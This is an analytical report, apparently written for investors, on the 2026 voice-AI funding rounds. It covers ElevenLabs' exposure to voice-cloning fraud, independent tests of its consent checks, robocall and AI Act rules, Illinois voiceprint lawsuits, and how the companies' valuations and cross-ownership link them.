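The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $600 a call. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million. Both cases concerned caller ID, not the cloned voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for AI-based deepfake robocalls* (2024). A jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025. He never answered a civil suit by three voters and the League of Women Voters. That November, a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) reached that sum by adding $500 under federal robocall law to $2,000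 under state election law and tripling the total because he had acted knowingly. Kramer said he would not pay the fine or the voters.

The robocall was about as notorious as a voice cloning case can be, but the FCC responded by restricting robocalls, not voice cloning. ElevenLabs was not a defendant in the civil suit, and its valuation tripled within a year. This weakens the argument in Sacra's *ElevenLabs risk of platform bans* that one notorious case could bring rules that make the whole product slower and more expensive. Legislators might react differently to a fake that changed an election result, whereas all three voters who sued over this one had recognised it as fake and still voted.

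### How much fraud uses a cloned voice

A New York man was sentenced to prison in 2025 for his part in a scam that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families by convincing them that a relative was in trouble. According to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), victims said the callers had used AI to imitate the relative, and one described hearing "my son's voice full of terror". Hassan names no software in the letter, and the evidence that AI was involved is the victims' account. NBC Miami points out that such scams are older than voice cloning, and a frightened parent might mistake a human impostor for their child.

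The official figures leave the same doubt. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, including scams that used no AI. That was nearly three times the 2020 total, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) data cited by the Consumer Federation of America (2026). The FBI put losses to AI-related scams at $893 million, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). Older victims lost nearly $8 billion to scams of every kind, and the Office of Senator Kelly's *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors* attributes more than $350 million of that, or about 4 percent, to AI.

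None of these totals counts voice cloning separately or shows which tools criminals used. The AI category also covers phishing messages written by AI. Some victims never suspect that a voice was synthetic, and others may mistake a human mimic for AI, so the figures could be too low or too high. Nobody can calculate ElevenLabs' share from such data.

Hassan also cites a Deloitte forecast that generative AI could enable $40 billion of fraud a year in the United States by 2027. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* gives the forecast's starting point as $12.3 billion in 2023. That starting point is almost fourteen times the amount the FBI linked to AI in 2025, so Deloitte was evidently projecting fraud in general, with AI as one reason for its growth.

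### What Consumer Reports found

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, asked in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* whether customers could clone someone's voice without their consent. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required them to tick a box or similarly state that they had the right to use the voice. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the researchers easily got past that check. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which was the hardest check to evade, though not impossible.

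ElevenLabs charged $5 for a clone. The price would hardly deter a thief, but a card payment at least leaves a record.

ElevenLabs replied that it screens customers, uses a "voice CAPTCHA" and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, and that it was adding signed metadata to its audio. None of this contradicts the result. A test with one employee's voice cannot show how often a check fails, but it did show that ElevenLabs did not check consent on the route the researchers took. The employee was also a more realistic target than a celebrity, because a grandparent scam imitates an ordinary grandchild.

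### ElevenLabs' safeguards

ElevenLabs' terms forbid cloning a voice without consent, and its software blocks celebrities and other high-risk voices, according to 2026 records from ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies. For its more accurate clones, ElevenLabs uses a voice CAPTCHA, in which the speaker reads a text aloud and software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. This check is much stronger than a tick box, but it protects people only if the company applies it to every kind of clone.

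The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American non-profit, tested the blocked list in 2024 by trying to clone the voices of eight politicians. ElevenLabs blocked all five from the United States and Britain but cloned Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, according to Michigan Public (2024). The company could add those names, but no list can include everyone whose cloned voice might be used to defraud their family by phone.

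Other safeguards work after the audio exists. ElevenLabs can trace a recording to the account that made it, as it evidently did with the robocall. The signed metadata, a tamper-evident note attached to the audio file under a standard called C2PA, is lost when someone plays the file over a phone line, which carries only the sound. Phone calls also strip out acoustic detail that detection tools rely on. ElevenLabs has supplied synthetic speech to Reality Defender, a detection company, which says the 295 hours it received make up about a fifth of its training data. Better detection would help a bank that screens its calls, but not a grandmother at home without the software.

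Consent checks also don't prevent fraud that doesn't depend on imitating a particular person. A romance scammer can use a pleasant stock voice, and ElevenLabs advertises hundreds of "flirty" ones, according to Hassan's letter. The company would have to detect such misuse from the script or the pattern of calls.

Both independent tests predate Eleven v4 and any checks that ElevenLabs has tightened since. In January 2024, five of its 40 employees moderated content, and Staniszewski said 99 percent of the uses the company saw were positive. Outsiders have no comparable figure for 2026.

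### The Senate's questions and American law

Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED on 16 April 2026. Her ten questions to ElevenLabs include how many users it has banned for fraud, how often people succeed in cloning a blocked voice, and whether its contracts make customers liable for misuse. Full answers would give outsiders their first good measure of the safeguards. But ElevenLabs can answer vaguely, because a letter from one senator doesn't have the legal force of a subpoena. A month earlier, another senator, Mark Warner, had included ElevenLabs in a letter about election deepfakes, as Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* reports.

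In February 2024 the FCC ruled that the existing ban on robocalls with an "artificial" voice covers AI-generated voices, which also gave state attorneys general more power to act, according to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls faces potential $6M fine from FCC* (2024). A company generally needs a person's consent before its voice agent calls them at home. Anyone called without consent can claim $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. A business whose agent made 100,000 of these calls could owe $50 million to $150 million.

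The rule does not affect agents that answer calls, which is what most customers in this market want them to do. It is a serious risk for outbound sales, mainly to the business that orders the calls. Kramer was liable even though contractors dialled the numbers. A supplier whose platform places the calls could also face claims, so it matters to ElevenLabs' investors who bears liability under its contracts.

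The United States has no general federal right over one's own voice. The bipartisan NO FAKES Act of 2026 would create one, with exceptions for news, parody and criticism, according to 5 Calls' *Support the NO FAKES Act to Regulate AI Replicas*. Some states have already passed their own laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects voices and can also apply to makers of software whose main purpose is unauthorised imitation. A general text-to-speech service has a good defence against such a claim, because most of its customers don't imitate anyone.

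Ordinary consumer law may be a bigger threat. Consumer Reports argued that voice cloning products with minimal safeguards may already break it. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify for relying on little more than a tick box to confirm consent. ElevenLabs used the same method when Consumer Reports tested it, so a ruling against Speechify would put pressure on ElevenLabs to require stronger proof of consent for every clone, if it hasn't already.

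Such a rule would probably cost ElevenLabs little revenue. People who clone their own voices could comply by reading out a sentence. Even if the 1 percent of uses that Staniszewski did not call positive brought in 1 percent of revenue, losing that revenue would reduce November's ARR by $7 million.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Developers must design voice agents to let people know they are talking to software, unless this is obvious. Developers of speech generators must mark the audio as artificial in a form that other software can detect. Anyone who uses such a tool to publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter duties for art and satire. Under a compromise that EU negotiators reached in May, developers of generators on sale before August had until 2 December to add the marking. Eleven v4 came out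 in late September, so the extension probably did not cover it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent of ElevenLabs' estimated 2025 revenue is about $6 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million (about $17 million), which is small compared with the more than $550 million it raised in its Series D.

The duty to identify an agent as software could matter more to customers. In the hiring experiment described earlier, the agent identified itself at the start and 5 percent of applicants refused to continue. If another 5 percent of service calls went to staff for that reason, the American company in the earlier example would save 44 percent instead of 49. The duty may also weaken in practice if, as Staniszewski predicts, people soon assume they are talking to AI when they contact a business. Companies could then argue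 that the agent is obviously software.

### Lawsuits by voice actors and journalists

Two audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs in August 2024, alleging that it had cloned their voices without consent and let customers use the clones, "Bella" and "Adam", for free (Pappas, 2024, *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices*). The parties settled a year later on confidential terms.

A larger case began in Chicago on 11 May 2026. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), filed for seven journalists, podcasters and narrators, accuses ElevenLabs of taking "voiceprints" from their published recordings to train its models. Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint. The same lawyers filed eight parallel suits that week, against Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung.

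The Act allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Loevy & Loevy argue that each person can recover separately under five of its provisions. They allege that ElevenLabs trained its models on hundreds of thousands of speakers, but the Act would probably cover only a small share of them because it is an Illinois law. The possible damages therefore vary widely.

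| People covered | One negligent violation each | Five reckless violations each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | $1 million | $25 million |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $250 million |
| 50,000 | $50 million | $1.25 billion |

Settlements under the Act have ranged just as widely. Facebook paid $650 million over facial recognition in 2020. In the first settlement over voiceprints, Whole Foods paid $300,000 to 330 warehouse workers, or about $900 each, as Meisel (2026) reports in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*. At that rate, 10,000 people would receive $9 million in total.

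The plaintiffs first have to show that the companies used their recordings. Apple's lawyers argue that the plaintiffs allege only that the recordings are available on the internet, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that in August Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the cases against them.

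A second dispute is whether training produces a voiceprint at all. According to Meisel, experts think the cases could depend on whether the voiceprints are identifiable. Some cloning systems turn a recording into a list of numbers that looks a lot like a voiceprint. ElevenLabs would have a better defence if its models did not use such lists, but it has not published enough about the models for outsiders to tell whether they do.

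Meta won a separate California voiceprint suit in September because the judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). ElevenLabs will find that defence harder to use against people who say it took their recordings from other companies' platforms without asking them.

The plaintiffs also want the court to order ElevenLabs to destroy its models or retrain them without the disputed recordings. Complying could cost more than the damages, because the complaint covers every main model family up to v3, and the company would have to find replacement recordings, retrain, and keep serving customers in the meantime. Such an order would be unusually severe, and most large cases under the Act have settled, but the threat alone gives the plaintiffs bargaining power. Preferred stock would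 not protect investors, because a company must pay a court judgment before its shareholders get anything.

### Licensed voices

In November 2025 ElevenLabs opened its Iconic Marketplace, where businesses can ask to use famous voices. Michael Caine, Matthew McConaughey and the estates of Maya Angelou and Alan Turing must approve each commercial use. The Illinois plaintiffs cite the marketplace as proof that ElevenLabs can ask for consent when it wants to. Getting approval for a new advertisement is easier than tracing every speaker in a huge training set, but ElevenLabs is partly responsible for that difficulty if it collected recordings without noting who was speaking.

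Licensing is still a small cost for ElevenLabs. By July 2026, ElevenLabs had paid voice owners $22 million, about 4 percent of the roughly $550 million it had earned, judging by its ARR. These payments are also a poor substitute for a narrator's old income. Traditional narration costs $250 to $400 per finished hour, according to Loevy & Loevy, while an hour of Eleven v3 lists at $4.95. Even a narrator who received that whole price would need customers to generate 50 to 80 hours of speech to match the fee for one hour of traditional narration.

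Court rulings may make voice licences more valuable. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court recognised a right to one's voice for the first time in Japan. The anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda had sued over a TikTok account that used an AI voice resembling his in more than 180 videos, according to Yamaguchi (2026), in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*. The judge held that using a voice without permission to exploit its commercial appeal infringes the speaker's publicity rights. Japanese advertisers that want a famous voice now have a stronger reason to pay for a licence, and ElevenLabs already has a marketplace for such licences.

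### Who gains from stricter rules

Consent checks, audio marking and fraud monitoring cost roughly as much to develop for a thousand customers as for a million, so they are a greater burden on small suppliers. A bank that buys voice agents will also want a supplier that can document where its voices came from and help when something goes wrong. Article 50 applies to free models too, but anyone who downloads one can remove the marking or skip a consent check. Criminals may therefore prefer free models, and strict rules on commercial services could shift fraud to them without reducing it much.

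Google benefits from these rules at least as much as ElevenLabs does, since it has more lawyers and can spread compliance costs over a far larger business. The Illinois suits are worse for ElevenLabs than for its competitors. It is the only voice specialist among the nine defendants, and a settlement that would be minor for Alphabet or Apple could use up a good part of its Series D. Speechify and Cartesia, which sell similar voices for less, are not defendants.

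## What the rounds had in common and where they differed

Deepgram, Parloa, LiveKit, Decagon and ElevenLabs announced their rounds within about three weeks and raised $1.33 billion between them. ElevenLabs raised 38 percent of that. Later investors in its Series D bring the total to more than $1.38 billion and ElevenLabs' share to 40 percent.

| Company | Announced in 2026 | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Layer | Revenue multiple | Step up from previous round |
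|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|---:|---|
| Deepgram | 13 January | $130 million | $1.3 billion | AVP | Speech models | about 22 | not given |
| Parloa | 15 January | $350 million | $3 billion | General Catalyst | Finished agents | 30 to 60 | 3× in six to eight months |
| LiveKit | 22 January | $100 million | $1 billion | Index Ventures | Infrastructure | unknown | not given |
| Decagon | 27 January | $250 million | $4.5 billion | Coatue, Index Ventures | Finished agents | about 80 to 90 | 3× in under six months |
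| ElevenLabs | 4 February | $500 million | $11 billion | Sequoia | Models and agents | 33 | 3.3× in a year |

Only ElevenLabs' multiple uses a revenue figure from the company. Deepgram's and Decagon's use outside estimates, and Parloa's range assumes ARR of $50 million to $100 million.

ElevenLabs accounts for 53 percent of the combined valuation, well above its share of the money raised, because it sold a smaller stake than the other companies. Parloa sold nearly 12 percent, Deepgram and LiveKit 10 percent each, Decagon 5.6 percent and ElevenLabs 4.5 percent, so the two companies with the highest valuations sold the smallest stakes. The stake sizes assume that every valuation includes the new cash, as Hills reports for ElevenLabs in *ElevenLabs Raises $500 Million in Series D Led by Sequoia*.

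Decagon's valuation also grew faster than its revenue. The valuation tripled, while annualised revenue somewhat more than doubled, from about $23 million in August 2025 to between $50 million and $57 million at the time of the round. These revenue figures are interpolated from outside estimates.

### The deals around them

*Investors Go Hard for Voice AI* (Renbarger, 2026), an article for the newsletter Newcomer, covers ElevenLabs' round under a headline about January's deals. ElevenLabs announced the round in February, but the grouping is fair because the talks at $11 billion had already leaked in January. The article cites a June 2025 prediction by Tom Hulme, a managing partner at the venture firm GV, that voice would be the next frontier for AI interfaces. GV has since invested in line with that prediction, leading a round at Decagon's rival Sierra and joining one at Synthesia.

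Smaller companies also raised money. Gradium, a Paris company that develops voice models, raised a $70 million seed round in December 2025. A seed round is normally a startup's first substantial funding, so investors were paying mainly for what the team might build. Keenable's *Voice AI fundraising snowballed*, a list compiled by software, later put the round at $100 million and included NVIDIA among the investors, but it is a weak source and may have counted money raised later.

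Phonic sells both its own voice models and the software to run agents on them, so it competes with both Deepgram and LiveKit. Its customers use its products mostly for support calls, but also for trucking logistics and healthcare paperwork. Two people told Renbarger that First Round Capital and Felicis had invested in its Series A, which followed a $4 million seed round in 2024. Netomi, by contrast, sold customer support software to companies such as United Airlines and Paramount+ before adding voice. It was reportedly close to a Series C of at least $100 million.

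Sierra is much larger. The company, founded by Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor, sells customer service agents, as Decagon and Parloa do, but it charges for results such as a resolved problem or a paid insurance claim. In *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), Sierra announced in November that it was raising $1.75 billion, $420 million more than the five earlier rounds combined, at a $30 billion valuation. That was almost double its valuation in May, according to Stanciuc.

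Sierra's valuation is close to 75 times its ARR of just over $400 million, far above the multiple of 47 in ElevenLabs' reported talks. Sierra's multiple was earlier nearly 100, based on Sacra's figures of a $10 billion valuation and just over $100 million in ARR. It fell because the valuation tripled while ARR roughly quadrupled.

### What the market totals count

Funding totals for the whole voice market vary so widely that most comparisons between them are meaningless. CallSphere's *Voice AI Funding Rounds Q1 2026* (2026) gives $559 million across ten deals in the first quarter and attributes the figure to Tracxn, a company database. That total can't include all five rounds, which add up to more than twice as much, or even all four January rounds, which come to $830 million.

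CallSphere, which sells voice agents, names ElevenLabs, Deepgram, Gradium and a $14 million deal at Rebar as the quarter's headline rounds. Those four alone total $714 million, though Gradium's belongs to the previous quarter. Tracxn may have put some of the companies in another category, or CallSphere may have copied an incomplete count.

At the other extreme, Renbarger (2026), in *Voice AI Investment Surges as Enterprise Applications Gain Traction*, reports more than $7 billion for the same quarter. That count includes Synthesia and Runway, whose main products are video. Speech Technology's *Cash Flows in to Speech Company Coffers* repeats the total and lists Synthesia's round at $200 million and Runway's at $315 million. Those two rounds and the five together make up only about a quarter of the $7 billion, so much of the rest probably went to companies for which voice is one feature among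 several.

A narrower CB Insights count, cited by Activant Capital, shows voice companies raising $371 million in the first seven months of 2025. ElevenLabs and Parloa alone raised $300 million of new money in that period. The difference in definition probably explains most of the gap between this count and the $7 billion, which would otherwise imply that monthly investment grew about 44-fold in a year.

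In Keenable's list, 50 of 87 companies raised their latest round in 2026, compared with 29 in 2025 and seven in 2024. The list counts only each company's latest round and omits earlier ones, such as ElevenLabs' deals of 2024 and 2025, so the numbers would rise this way even if funding had been steady.

### Why the money came when it did

Speech models had improved, call centres had begun to buy AI agents, and investors had a lot of money for AI of every kind. Any of these could explain why the rounds came so close together, but each explanation leads to different predictions.

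If better models were the cause, investors should have favoured the companies that make them and funded new model makers before they had many customers. Deepgram, ElevenLabs and Gradium fit this pattern. Stephenson, Deepgram's chief executive, told SiliconANGLE that buyers had dismissed voice because of Siri and clumsy phone menus, but changed their minds in 2025.

Doctors at HonorHealth, a hospital network in Phoenix, had long wanted automatic note-taking, but the software was not good enough until recently. They tried it about a decade ago and gave up on it. In February 2026 the network introduced Abridge, which records appointments and drafts the medical notes. Renbarger reports that HonorHealth bought 500 licences for about 3,000 doctors and physician assistants, and that within two months more than 150 other doctors were waiting for one.

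Phone agents had not improved as decisively. Stephenson's standard is a reply within 500 ms, but most of the agents in Meyer and colleagues' simulated bank calls took more than a second. Investors also paid their highest multiple for Decagon, which buys speech software from Deepgram. Better models help Decagon too, but if investors expected model makers to keep most of the profit, Deepgram's multiple should have been closer to Decagon's.

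If call-centre demand was the cause, the money should have gone to companies with large paying customers whose spending was rising. Decagon and Parloa fit best. Decagon had added more than 100 large paying customers in a year. Sacra puts Parloa's net revenue retention at 150 percent, which means that customers who paid a combined $100 a year earlier now pay $150, after accounting for those who left. ElevenLabs fits too. In January Revolut started using its agents for support in Britain and the rest of Europe, covering more than four million customers, and in February Klarna made an ElevenLabs agent the first to answer calls to its American support line, according to Sacra.

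That demand was still unproven in January. LiveKit acknowledged in its funding announcement that many large companies' projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Deepgram's lead investor, AVP, wrote of a future trillion-dollar market, but employers spend perhaps $170 billion a year on call-centre workers worldwide, on the rough assumption used earlier. Later figures are much better evidence of demand. Sierra's ARR passed $400 million, and large organisations came to supply more than half of ElevenLabs' revenue. Investors who bet on call centres in January were right that demand would grow, though they invested before most of the sales had appeared.

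If plentiful capital was the cause, prices should have risen across AI, including at companies outside voice, and even businesses that didn't need money should have raised it. Deepgram's chief executive said the company raised money it didn't need. The high multiples for Cohere and Mistral, described earlier, also show that investors paid such prices outside voice. In the week of Decagon's announcement, Garfinkle (2026) wrote in Fortune about seed and Series A rounds above $100 million, a size once associated with mature companies.

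American venture deals reached $267.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the previous record, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals* puts AI investment for the quarter at $255.5 billion, slightly more than in all of 2025. The five voice rounds made up about 0.5 percent of that AI total, and even the broadest count of voice funding comes to less than 3 percent.

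Most startups received none of this money. PitchBook (2026) found that $195.6 billion went to five companies. Excluding the five largest deals, American venture investment fell from the previous quarter, according to Axios' *Venture capital is not what it was* (2026). The record total also counts all of OpenAI's $122 billion, although the company had received only a small part of it.

Capital was plentiful for companies that investors had picked as likely winners, and scarcer elsewhere. Money for venture funds was just as concentrated, with five firms collecting 73 percent of new commitments in the quarter. A firm with billions to invest needs companies that can take $100 million or more at a time, and voice AI had only a few. Better models and early sales help explain why investors chose these five companies, but not why Decagon's valuation rose faster than its revenue. Competition among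 well-funded investors is a more convincing explanation for that.

### Who owns, supplies and buys from whom

The five prices are less independent than they look, because many investors bought into several of the companies. Some of these investors are also customers.

| Shareholder | Owns shares in | Customer of |
|---|---|---|
| Index Ventures | LiveKit, Decagon, Netomi | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | ElevenLabs, Decagon | – |
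| Sequoia | ElevenLabs, Sierra | – |
| Lightspeed | ElevenLabs, Sierra | – |
| Tiger Global | Deepgram, Sierra | – |
| Altimeter | LiveKit, Parloa | – |
| EQT | ElevenLabs, Parloa | – |
| BlackRock | Deepgram, ElevenLabs | – |
| Salesforce | LiveKit, ElevenLabs, Netomi | LiveKit, ElevenLabs |
| Deutsche Telekom | ElevenLabs, Decagon | ElevenLabs, Decagon |
| SAP | Deepgram | Parloa |
| Santander | ElevenLabs | ElevenLabs, Sierra |

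Some of these holdings belong to separate funds or venture arms. Andreessen Horowitz owns part of both ElevenLabs and Decagon, so it gains whichever wins a contract with a bank. That protects it against backing the wrong company, but not against banks deciding they need fewer voice agents.

Customers that own shares in a supplier may still buy from its competitors. Santander invested in ElevenLabs, but Sierra also names the bank as a customer. Deutsche Telekom buys agents from both ElevenLabs and Decagon. Large companies may be using different suppliers for different jobs, or comparing them before committing to one.

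Salesforce has the most complicated position because it also sells its own customer service agents, called Agentforce. LiveKit cites those agents as proof that voice AI works at large scale. Each contract that goes to Agentforce instead of Decagon or Parloa could bring LiveKit more traffic.

Deepgram, too, competes with some of its own customers, including Decagon and Sierra. ElevenLabs' co-founder Dabkowski has invested in Bland, which also makes voice agents. Speech Technology lists Twilio's venture arm as an investor in Coval, which measures the speed of products from Deepgram, and Twilio owns shares in Deepgram as well. In Coval's May test, Deepgram was the slowest of the three services quoted earlier, so there is no sign that Coval favoured Twilio's interests.

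### How a fall in demand could spread

Suppose a retailer runs a million minutes of calls a month on LiveKit Cloud, with Deepgram's live transcription and ElevenLabs' Flash voice, and the agent speaks half the time. At list prices, Deepgram earns $7,700 a month and ElevenLabs about $20,600. If customers complain and the retailer sends half its calls back to staff, Deepgram loses about $46,000 in yearly revenue, ElevenLabs loses about $124,000, and LiveKit loses traffic. At the multiples investors paid in early 2026, that decision would take about $1 million off Deepgram's valuation and $4 million off ElevenLabs'.

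If many retailers did the same, investors would probably also lower the multiple. A 20 percent fall in ElevenLabs' February ARR and a drop in the multiple from 33 to 20 would cut its valuation from $11 billion to $5.3 billion. A fund that owned shares in several of these companies would then have losses on all of them and might refuse to join any of their next rounds. Young companies that depend on new funding would have to cut costs, including the speech software they buy from one another, so even a supplier whose product still worked well could lose revenue.

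The Bank of England fears a much larger version of this. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is becoming more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. These companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion and could become harder to meet if expectations of AI revenue fell.

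The voice rounds are tiny beside those sums, and the companies raised the money by selling shares. If one of them failed, its shareholders would lose money, but the round would not leave any bank with a large unpaid loan. Voice companies are therefore more likely to be hurt by such a crisis than to cause one. Falling prices for listed AI companies would lower what private investors will pay, and more expensive borrowing for data centres could raise the cost of running the models. Share prices had fallen shortly before the report, when companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week, though prices partly recovered. The Bank found that spillovers between markets had so far been limited.

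Sierra responds to concerns about a bubble by pointing to its customers, sixteen of which date from before 1900, including JPMorganChase and HSBC. Old, heavily regulated companies are unlikely to buy on a whim, and because Sierra charges for results, its revenue is better evidence that its agents do useful work than a list of pilot projects would be. An investor who paid 75 times ARR can still lose money, even if these customers are happy with their agents.

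A company struggling while its suppliers and rivals kept growing would be better evidence that one company's trouble doesn't spread to others. Events in the autumn partly fit that pattern. In October Decagon was reportedly looking for a buyer, but in November Sierra nearly doubled its May valuation and ElevenLabs was in talks at a $33 billion valuation. Investors seem to have attributed Decagon's difficulty to competition. Deepgram supplies both Decagon and Sierra, so it might keep a client's transcription minutes even when that client moves from one to the other.

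Decagon's revenue was still growing, however, so this did not test a general fall in demand. Revenue from customers who own no shares and don't depend on venture funding would be a better guide to that, as would the minimum payments those customers have promised. ElevenLabs has some protection in its audiobook and video customers, and Deepgram can sell transcripts of calls that people answer. If those sales held up, a cut in call centres' use of AI agents need not cause a slump across the whole market.
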